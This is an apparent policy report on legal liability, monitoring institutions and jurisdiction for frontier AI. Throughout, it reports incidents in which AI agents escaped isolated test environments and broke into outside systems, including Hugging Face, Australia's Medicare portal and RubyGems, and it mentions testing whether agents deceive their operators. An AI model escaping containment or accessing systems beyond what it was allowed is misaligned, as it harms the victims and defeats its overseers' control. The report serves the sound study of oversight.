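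In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over harm from ChatGPT, with claims that include negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Because ChatGPT is a product already on sale, the suit may do more than the Hugging Face cases to show how courts apply ordinary liability rules to AI models.

### Why computer-crime law fits badly

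The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or went beyond the access they had. Fischer and Presta argue that when an AI system acts by itself, it is unclear who should be held responsible under this law.

Robert Morris, the student who lost control of his program in 1988, said he had never meant to cause damage. The appeal court upheld his conviction because the intent requirement covered only access, and he had meant his program to enter other people's computers. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff apparently meant the agents to stay inside the test. Prosecutors can't easily rely on the agents' intentions instead, because the law doesn't treat a model as a person who can commit a crime, or as an employee whose intentions can be attributed to the company.

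California's law is slightly easier to apply, because it covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses someone else's computer or causes it to be accessed. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports LASST's claim that OpenAI employees or officers acted with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness generally means believing something is very likely true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. LASST's best evidence may be its allegation that OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, shortly before the attack. If OpenAI knew then that agents were still likely to get out, restarting looks reckless at least. If it honestly believed it had fixed the problem, the decision may have been careless, but carelessness doesn't meet the law's knowledge requirement.

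Congress could extend the federal crime to reckless or careless access, but that would threaten researchers and ordinary programmers whose software misbehaves. A civil duty on developers to keep their agents out of other people's computers, and to pay compensation when they fail, would fit the problem much better. Prosecutors could then reserve criminal charges for people who send an agent to attack, or let one continue once they know what it is doing.

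### What each rule gives a company a reason not to find

Each way of assigning responsibility also affects what developers look for. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having a dangerous skill, and an unusual test that costs $2 million would always find it. Removing the skill would cost $20 million. If left in the model, the skill would have a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in damage.

Testing and then removing anything found costs $3 million on average, while skipping the test leaves an expected $5 million of damage. The developer should therefore run the test, but whether it has a financial reason to do so depends on the law.

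Under negligence, a court may decide that a reasonable developer wouldn't run such an unusual test. The company then owes nothing for skipping it, but if it ran the test and found the skill, it would have to spend $20 million or risk a much worse lawsuit. Negligence law therefore gives companies a reason to run only the tests everyone else runs. Courts can correct this by requiring more than industry custom, as Hand did with the radios, but only after the harm has occurred.

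If skipping a test creates a 0.5% chance of $1 billion in harm, strict liability gives a large company a reason to run the test, because it would otherwise face an expected loss of $5 million. A company worth only $100 million can't pay more than that, so its expected loss is just $500,000. The defence for undiscoverable defects can also discourage developers from inventing better tests. Once a developer publishes a better test, it can no longer use the defence for capabilities the test would find, so its own liability can increase.

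Compulsory insurance ensures that someone can pay for harm caused by a small company. An insurer covering the whole $1 billion would charge an untested developer about $5 million, and could charge much less after a clean test. But insurers need some idea of the odds, and copies of one model could cause thousands of claims in the same week. In late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. Congress faced a similar shortage of cover for nuclear power in 1957. American reactor operators now buy about $500 million of private insurance per site and must contribute to a shared fund of more than $15 billion after a bad accident. Frontier developers could pool their risks too, which would give each a reason to care about the others' testing, but they might still hide bad results from an insurer to keep their premiums down.

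A regulator can enforce a statutory duty of care, like the one senators were negotiating in September, before anyone is hurt. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 is an example. In 1993 an appeal court upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees under the Act for exposing the public to a risk of legionnaires' disease, although prosecutors hadn't shown that anyone caught it. The Act also requires employers to prove that they couldn't reasonably have done more. A similar duty could require an AI developer to run the unusual test whether or not it made financial sense. Its weakness is that a company may look only for what its regulator asks about, which can't include a skill nobody has imagined.

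| Rule | What it rewards looking for | What a company may prefer not to find |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Dangers that careful competitors test for | Anything that only an unusual test would reveal |
| Strict liability | Any danger the company could afford to pay for | Disasters larger than the company's assets, and new tests that would remove its defence |
| Compulsory insurance | Dangers that affect the premium | Bad results it would have to show the insurer |
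| Statutory duty of care | Dangers the regulator asks about | Evidence of dangers outside the regulator's list |

Strict liability backed by insurance is the best basis for compensating bystanders, who can't inspect a model or refuse its risks. Developers should also owe a duty of care, to address disasters too large for any insurer to cover. Neither rule fully removes the advantage a developer gains from not knowing what its model can do, so courts should also be able to presume that a test the developer unreasonably skipped would have found the danger. The directive does something similar when a company fails to disclose evidence. To rebut the presumption, the developer would have to run the test and show that it would have missed the dangerous capability.

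## What monitoring institutions would have to do

A court can usually make a developer pay for skipping a test only after somebody has been hurt. Preventing the harm requires people who continually look for dangerous capabilities and have the power to act on what they find.

### Six tasks

Monitoring institutions would have to test models for dangerous capabilities, because developers don't choose each skill a model acquires, and test again after release, because users keep adding tools. Tests miss things, so the institutions would also have to collect reports of what goes wrong in use and investigate the causes, which are seldom clear from the reports. People mostly find what they are already looking for, so someone should also watch for capabilities that nobody has thought to test for. None of this protects anyone unless somebody can order corrections and alert other developers, whose models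 may have the same skill.

| Task | Access | Staff | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before and after release | The model without its safeguards, and again after each major update | Specialists in hacking, biology and other dangerous fields, with plenty of computing power | To demand access |
| Collect incidents and near misses | Reports from developers, employees and victims | A few analysts | To require reports and protect the people who make them |
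| Investigate the serious ones | Agents' logs, training records and the staff involved | Engineers who can also interview people | To preserve and seize records, and to require testimony |
| Watch for unlisted capabilities | Samples of real use, raw test results and customers' complaints | Curious generalists with time to spare | To look without naming a suspicion |
| Order corrections | The other teams' findings | Engineers and lawyers | To restrict or suspend a model, subject to the courts |
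| Publish what the body learns | All of the above | Editors who know what would help an attacker | To publish over a developer's objection |

Investigators depend on records. Airliners must carry recorders built to survive a crash, and an agent's log serves the same purpose. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because it had kept records of its agents' runs and went back through them. Keeping such logs for a year should cost a developer little, because one terabyte holds 5,000 runs of 50 million tokens each, at about four characters a token. Customers' logs contain private information, so investigators should need a court's permission to read them.

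Watching for unlisted capabilities is the hardest of these tasks to organise, because nobody can say in advance what the staff should look for. Reading real sessions at random is unlikely to reveal them. If a model does something alarming and new in one session in 100,000, an analyst who reads 1,000 sessions has a 1% chance of seeing it. If software could pick out the strangest 1% of sessions, and these included half of the alarming ones, about one in 2,000 of the selected sessions would be alarming. An analyst who read 1,000 of them would have a 39% chance of seeing one. But the software would have to detect strange sessions when nobody can specify which kinds of strangeness matter.

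Health inspectors can already inspect restaurant kitchens without suspecting a violation, and a kitchen is much easier to understand than a frontier model. Some companies will still see a similar power over AI developers as permission to search indiscriminately for wrongdoing.

One office can't comfortably do all six jobs. People report less to an office that can punish them, so the office that collects reports of near misses shouldn't also order corrections. Similarly, the testers who approved a model shouldn't investigate why it later failed.

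### CAISI, the British institute and the AI Office

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Developers sometimes give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic fixed several weaknesses found during its work with CAISI.

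CAISI has no power to block a release and no permanent basis in law. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. Arrangements that rest on a president's decision can disappear quickly. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day back in office, and 17 months later he signed an order for a voluntary review (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

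Britain's AISI grew out of a taskforce that ministers set up in 2023 with £100 million. It depends on developers' cooperation and can't forbid anything. Its strength is research. It has published more about the limits of its own tests than most government bodies have, and this work covers how much of a model's capability a test can miss when the token cap is low.

The European Union's AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that would use the new powers had only 36 people. METR has six people inside Anthropic alone, and placing six at each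 of six developers would take the European unit's entire staff.

| Task | CAISI | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models | By agreement | By agreement | Can demand access, though lawyers dispute whether this covers models still under test |
| Collect incidents | No general duty to report to it | No general duty to report to it | Developers must report serious incidents |
| Investigate | If the developer cooperates | If the developer cooperates | Yes |
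| Watch for unlisted capabilities | As far as its agreements allow | Through its own research | Independent scientists can alert it to a risk |
| Order corrections | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |
| Publish | Some evaluations | Much of its research | Within strict confidentiality rules |

The Europeans therefore have the powers but few people, and most of the developers are on another continent. AISI has publicly shown more technical skill than the other two, but a developer that disliked its findings could stop sending it models. CAISI's lack of powers is the most serious gap because it is in the developers' own country.

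### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026: *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

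The terms take up a single page. Under the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and how they behave, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and to keep them from hacking into other systems.
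- An internal team to check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that problems get fixed.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

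The accord's defenders can point out that it took effect at once, while the Senate's talks had stalled. Six fierce competitors signed it, including one whose chief executive wants to slow development and several whose leaders don't. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defended the accord as a way to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). A public promise may also have some legal force, because American regulators can sue a company for deceiving its customers. A firm that advertised an independent audit it never commissioned would risk such a suit.

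Critics object that the companies are still checking themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Two weeks earlier, in their letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories had rejected this kind of arrangement, arguing that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow".

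The critics gained support on the day of the signing, when *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the company already had people who could see the danger. The accord's board committee is meant to deal with executives who ignore warnings, and it might if staff can reach it directly. But its members are still directors of a company that wants to sell the model.

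The accord's four layers are much like those large American companies use to oversee their finances. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had internal controls, internal auditing, an outside auditor and an audit committee. The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for it, so it risked losing a lot of money if it annoyed its client. Congress responded in 2002 with three reforms that the accord lacks: it created a public board to inspect auditors, stopped them from selling most other services to the companies they audit, and threatened executives with prison if they knowingly certified false accounts.

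The proposal is weakest on unlisted capabilities, because the outside auditor would assess the company's controls but would not search the model for capabilities nobody listed. Suppose the controls cover hacking, pathogens and chemical weapons, and the model is extremely good at persuading lonely people to hand over their savings. The auditor would confirm that every control works as intended, and the board committee would hear that all is well. Under the words "areas like", a company may look further but doesn't have to.

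### Accident investigators and near-miss reports

METR, the AI Office and California's attorney general have looked into the Hugging Face attack, each for a different purpose. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Sam Altman about plans for a Senate subcommittee to investigate it, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Nobody has the standing job of finding the cause and publishing it so others can benefit.

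In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has that job. It has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. The board can only make recommendations, which the department has to answer within 90 days but doesn't have to accept. A victim's lawyers can't use the board's report as evidence in a damages case, which gives companies less reason to fight its conclusions.

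Accident investigators should be independent of the regulator because the regulator may have helped to cause the accident. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The NTSB found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly to a certain fault, without properly considering how multiple alarms would distract them. The aviation regulator had accepted Boeing's assessments. If CAISI tested a model that later broke into a hospital's computer systems, it would be in the same position as the aviation regulator, and another body should investigate.

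An AI accident board would be good at explaining known failures, such as how agents got out of an isolated test and who ignored the signs. It would also be best placed to determine whether a capability was unintended, since it could compare the developer's account with the training records. But it can't start until somebody notices an accident. An airliner crash is obvious, but OpenAI apparently didn't notice the Medicare breach for weeks. For a skill such as designing a pathogen, the first accident might already be the disaster everybody wanted to prevent.

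Near-miss reporting starts before an accident happens. In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too soon and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which had no such power, took over the scheme.

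A similar scheme for AI would reveal patterns that no single company can see. If agents at three developers had each tried to escape a test in the same way, an analyst could warn a fourth. The scheme would also handle unlisted capabilities better than the other institutional models here, because people describe events in their own words instead of choosing from set categories. Someone could report, for example, that "the model did something odd with the valve software."

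The scheme would still face two problems. The waiver that encourages pilots to report would do little for an AI engineer without protection against dismissal, because she has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear her employer. Users may also mistake a dangerous skill for good work. If an agent finishes a research task in ten minutes by breaking into a database, a busy user may be pleased with the result and not report it.

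### Resident examiners and drug approval

The proposal to put federal examiners inside AI companies has spread quickly. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, would give them full access to facilities and models while the models are being built. It cites the government's examiners at large banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon staff who oversee weapons production inside contractors' factories. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI now do something similar, but at the companies' invitation.

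Banks are the best test of the idea, and the record is mixed. In 2012, traders in one office of JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion, although about 65 federal examiners were working on site. The office was supposed to invest the bank's spare deposits, so it seemed an unlikely place for enormous bets on credit, and the examiners had paid it little attention. More examiners might have helped, but the main problem was that nobody expected such large risks in that office.

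Silicon Valley Bank failed differently in March 2023. Its Federal Reserve supervisors had found many problems, and 31 of their warnings were still open when it collapsed, but they had been slow to force it to act. An examiner therefore needs access to a company's offices and systems, and also a deadline after which a warning becomes an order.

Resident examiners at an AI company would catch things that documents leave out, such as a monitoring system that staff keep switching off or a worried conversation over lunch. How well they handled surprises would depend on their instructions. The November framework would give federal agencies six months to publish a scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Examiners would then check that each model's safeguards match its level. That is useful for those three dangers, but examiners who spend all day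 comparing safeguards with a table will be slow to notice a danger the table doesn't cover.

A drug company has to convince the regulator before it can sell a new drug. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, already a popular sedative in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), found the safety evidence thin and kept asking for more. In November 1961, while the company was still waiting for approval, doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market without needing birth defects on a list of harms to check for, because she had the power to say that the evidence wasn't good enough.

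This makes approval attractive for handling unlisted capabilities, but the approach is hard to transfer to AI. The evidence for a frontier model never meets medical standards, so a reviewer with Kelsey's power could refuse every model indefinitely. If the law instead specifies which tests are sufficient, the reviewer has a list again, and a model with an unlisted skill will pass. Delay is also a problem. The FDA aims to finish an ordinary review in about ten months, which is longer than Mythos Preview's estimated lead over the trend. During such a review, people would also invent tools that the reviewers had not tested.

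A combination of these would be better than any one alone. Examiners inside the company can see a model before it causes trouble, a separate office can collect reports of near misses, and an independent board can investigate the worst cases. Requiring a regulator's approval makes most sense for a model that has already shown an unexpected skill, since the regulator can then ask for evidence about that skill.

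### Three proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. In a release from Trahan's office that week, a supporter cited the model that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and said such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors". Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases. But ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

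Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to her release on Targeted News Service. The revised version would create an Office of AI Security, which could assign evaluators to developers and issue corrective orders. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published their outline the same day. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced that the act would include civil penalties and limit its emergency powers to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

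Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a six-point framework on 7 October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the plan. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, would write standards and update them as risks change. Government and outside testers would then test models continuously.

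| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act outline | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | A new Office of AI Security | CAISI, with the commerce secretary | NIST |
| Who examines models | Independent evaluators assigned to developers | Government evaluators inside the company | Government and outside testers, with independent audits |
| Binding federal standards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Corrections | Corrective orders, including a power to block | Civil penalties, blocks and emergency orders | Undecided, perhaps civil or criminal penalties |
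| Stage in early December | Summary | Outline | Principles |

Assigning evaluators is the most valuable idea in the FRONTIER Act, and there is good evidence for it from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three colleagues, describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for one major pollutant. Independent checks found that 59% did. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants polluted less.

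Repeating a measurement is harder with AI. A second auditor can measure the concentration of pollutants in a chimney's smoke, but there is no true list of a model's skills to check an evaluator's report against. The office could still give the same model to two teams that don't share methods. If one team finds a dangerous skill that the other missed, there are probably others that both missed.

Cantwell's framework is strongest on testing after release. An aide suggested that national-security experts should test whether a model can help design biological or nuclear weapons, while outside groups might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, Cantwell also said that the national laboratories and biodefence experts must take the lead. Dividing the work by subject makes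 sense for familiar dangers, but an unfamiliar danger has no specialists, so somebody would have to receive strange findings and decide who should look at them. Cantwell would also require "heightened review" for systems that show dangerous capabilities, but that helps only after somebody has found the capability.

The SAFE AI Act would grant the strongest powers of the three, and its evaluators wouldn't need a developer's invitation. Its emergency powers would suit a sudden discovery, provided the commerce secretary doesn't have to prove that a skill nobody understands yet poses an immediate danger. The sponsors describe the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes", and it would adapt better if its evaluators, too, had some time for open-ended work.

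If Congress adopted only one proposal, the SAFE AI Act would come closest to covering the six tasks. It would be stronger if a second team could check evaluators' findings, as in Gujarat, and if an accident board sat outside the Commerce Department. Without a separate board, the department would have to investigate models that its own staff had examined.

### Capture, pay and secrecy

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it regulates. This can happen without bribery, because officials can easily begin to see the subject as the companies do if the companies supply most of the information, experts and draft rules.

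Officials who have no draft rules of their own will tend to start from someone else's. OpenAI published a full framework for federal regulation in the same week as the June executive order, while Washington was searching for an approach and Sam Altman was meeting congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). There is nothing improper about a company proposing rules, and some of OpenAI's points are good. *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues, for instance, that only the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise, secure computing and close contact with other governments.

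In August, the administration settled its unpublished framework for reviewing models at a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller developers were unhappy. They had reason to be, because a small company can't prepare for rules that only its largest competitors have seen. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the document.

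A monitoring body should keep its exact test questions secret, because developers who could read them could train models to pass. It should also delay publishing some results, since they may describe weaknesses that nobody has repaired. But it should still disclose which models the rules cover, how long a review lasts and how a company can appeal. It should also publish how many models it tested, how many it sent back and what it couldn't test.

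Secrecy may grow if intelligence agencies lead the work. Intelligence officials know a great deal about foreign hackers, but they don't usually publish what they learn. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice-president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

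Pay is a more ordinary problem and easier to fix. CAISI's annual appropriation is $15 million. In June, Trahan and Obernolte's draft Great American AI Act, which preceded the FRONTIER Act, proposed raising it to $100 million. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) calls this an order of magnitude more, though it is nearer seven times. The draft would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal maximum of just under $200,000 a year. Frontier developers pay several times that, often with shares as well.

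The money could come from AI developers. User fees from drug makers cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on reviewing medicines. The drug makers negotiate the fees and the review deadlines with the agency every five years, which gives them a regular chance to press for faster approvals. Congress could avoid that by setting a levy itself. Five developers paying $20 million each would cover the $100 million, and none of them could withhold its share after a bad report.

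Higher pay won't resolve the conflict over hiring experts from AI developers. Collin Burns, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up Anthropic shares to become CAISI's director. He lost the job after four days because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. Excluding everyone who has worked at a frontier developer would leave few people who understand how these models are trained. It is more practical to require officials to sell their shares, stay off cases involving a recent employer, and wait a year or two before joining a company they examined. Senior American bank examiners already have to wait one year.

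The Burns case also shows that a monitoring body needs protection from the government. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' safeguards on autonomous weapons, and a judge later called the label "Orwellian". A director who can lose the job in a week may struggle to clear a model from a company the president dislikes, or to fail one from a company he favours. It would help to give the director a fixed term and allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, though the Supreme Court has become less willing to let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss officials.

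For now, American and British testers have to keep developers willing to let them in. Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck, quoted in SecureWorld, thinks that volunteering for CAISI's tests signals responsibility and stimulates demand for security products. A developer that gains from taking part is less likely to leave, but it can still decide which model to send, when to send it, and how much time to leave for testing. With a legal right of access, a monitoring body could arrive unannounced, choose a model that the company uses only internally, and keep testing until it stopped finding new skills or could explain why it had to stop.

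## Which government's rules apply

A government's legal right to inspect a model usually ends at its border. Suppose the translation firm trains its model in Virginia, and the model then shuts down a power station in Portugal. The Portuguese government would have to deal with the blackout, but its inspectors couldn't enter the data centre in Virginia. Congress could authorise American inspectors to enter, but it would have less reason to act because the blackout didn't affect American voters.

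Jurisdiction is a government's authority to apply its law to somebody. A government can have authority to make a rule without any practical way to enforce it. It usually claims authority over a developer on one of three grounds:

- The developer works or keeps its computers in the country.
- The developer sells its product there.
- The harm happens there, wherever the developer was.

Jurisdiction based on where harm occurs fits unintended harm badly, though it seems the natural basis for governing AI agents. Judge Learned Hand helped to establish it in American law in 1945, in a case about a Canadian company that had joined a foreign aluminium cartel. He held that American law covered the cartel's agreements if the companies had intended to affect imports into the United States and had done so. By contrast, apparently nobody at OpenAI intended an agent to break into Australia's Medicare portal.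 Since 1982, American competition law has covered most foreign conduct only if its effect was direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable. Under a similar test, an AI developer could dispute foreseeability twice, first over whether the court may hear the case and then over whether the developer was careless.

A government whose only claim to jurisdiction is that harm occurred on its territory also has little leverage. OpenAI's strategy chief came to Sydney for Australia's parliamentary inquiry, but its chief executive did not. A government with a large market has more leverage because it can threaten to shut a company out of that market.

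### One American rule or fifty

American states and the federal government also disagree about who decides. Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. It can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more than the federal rule does, or a floor, which lets them go further. The table draws on Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and, for June, on Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

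| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Clause in a budget bill | A ten-year moratorium | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order | Lawsuits by the Justice Department, and less broadband money for states with "onerous" laws | President Trump signed it |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework | A "minimally burdensome national standard" | A request to Congress |
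| 4 June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | A three-year override of laws on developing models | The FRONTIER Act followed it |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No "new substantive obligations" on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | Its sponsors are rewriting it |
| 19 November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | A floor, so stricter state laws survive | Summary only |

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the December order relies on lawsuits and money. The Justice Department can argue that a state law interferes too much with trade between states. That argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

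The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws about its use. This division is awkward because models acquire unintended capabilities during development. A state that learned of a new hacking skill could have stopped its hospitals from using the model, but it couldn't have required the developer to look for the skill in its next training run. Three years is also a long time to wait, because at the rate the British institute estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 200-fold in that time.

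In return, the draft would have turned the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal ones, which state attorneys general could still enforce. Fines could have reached $1 million a day, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called overriding state laws a "generational mistake", because Congress would limit what states could do about new harms. In September Stan reported that the Senate negotiators' draft would override state laws too.

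The industry's main argument for a single rule is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so nearly all of the saving depends on the group's guess about how much state laws slow adoption. The estimate also covers all state AI laws, not just those on frontier models, which apply to only a few companies.

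Those few laws are also similar. A developer that files every incident report within 72 hours will meet the ordinary deadline in all three states. Conflicting requirements would be more serious. If one state required developers to publish the results of a hacking test and another forbade it, no company could obey both, and a federal floor wouldn't resolve the conflict.

A better argument for one national rule is that developers usually sell the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state may set the rules for people in Ohio, who can't vote in that state. Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, emphasised developers' need for "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

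The strongest argument for letting states act is that Congress has not acted. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. By then, California's frontier AI law had been in force since January.

Supporters of state laws also argue that differences between them provide evidence about which rules work, but this is less true of frontier AI than of, say, speed limits. The same few companies will report to California, New York and Illinois, and they will probably meet the shortest deadline in every state, so nobody will be able to compare the effects of different deadlines. States would learn more by requiring different information. If Illinois required reports of near misses and California didn't, a year of reports to Illinois would give California a good idea of what its own rules missed.

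A floor is the better choice while Congress has so little experience of its own to rely on. Congress should pair it with a narrow federal power to set aside a state rule that makes another state's rule impossible to obey. Democrats will hold the House majority in the next Congress, which probably makes a ceiling less likely than it looked in June.

### The European inquiry

Unlike Australia, the European Union has leverage over foreign AI companies. Its AI Act applies to those that sell AI in the EU (Euronews, 2026), so the AI Office can question OpenAI and Anthropic even though both are in California.

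*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. One case is the attack on Hugging Face, and in the other, an Anthropic model being tested got into the systems of three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the first requests for information, which went to developers of advanced models around the world and covered, among other things, whether the models run in environments they can't break out of.

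Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU. Opening a case would not mean that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken the law. The EU's rules for such cases have applied since 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they cover how developers must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how companies can respond to its preliminary findings.

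Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Both happened during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, describes the Act as "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing something on the market (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission replies that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run.

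The Commission's reply is convincing for a model that the developer later sells in Europe, because the duties can then cover its earlier training, but less so for a model that nobody ever sells. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack.

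A model might still fall under the Act even if it is never sold. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A company that lets its Paris staff work with an unreleased agent may therefore be covered, and so may one whose agent produces output that people use in the EU. Pistillo concludes that internal use arguably counts unless the company built and used the model solely for scientific research. But testing before internal use arguably doesn't count.

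If that reading is right, OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because its agents were taking part in a test. But the exemption for tests makes sense mainly because they normally stay in the laboratory. The Act already withholds it from "testing in real world conditions", but its drafters had deliberate trials in mind, and OpenAI didn't intend its agents to reach the real world. European lawmakers could settle the question by ending the exemption as soon as a model under test enters an outsider's system. Otherwise, a developer might owe less for the escape of a model it considers too dangerous to sell than for the escape of one already on the market.

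The duty to report incidents is also disputed. According to Soares, the EU has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

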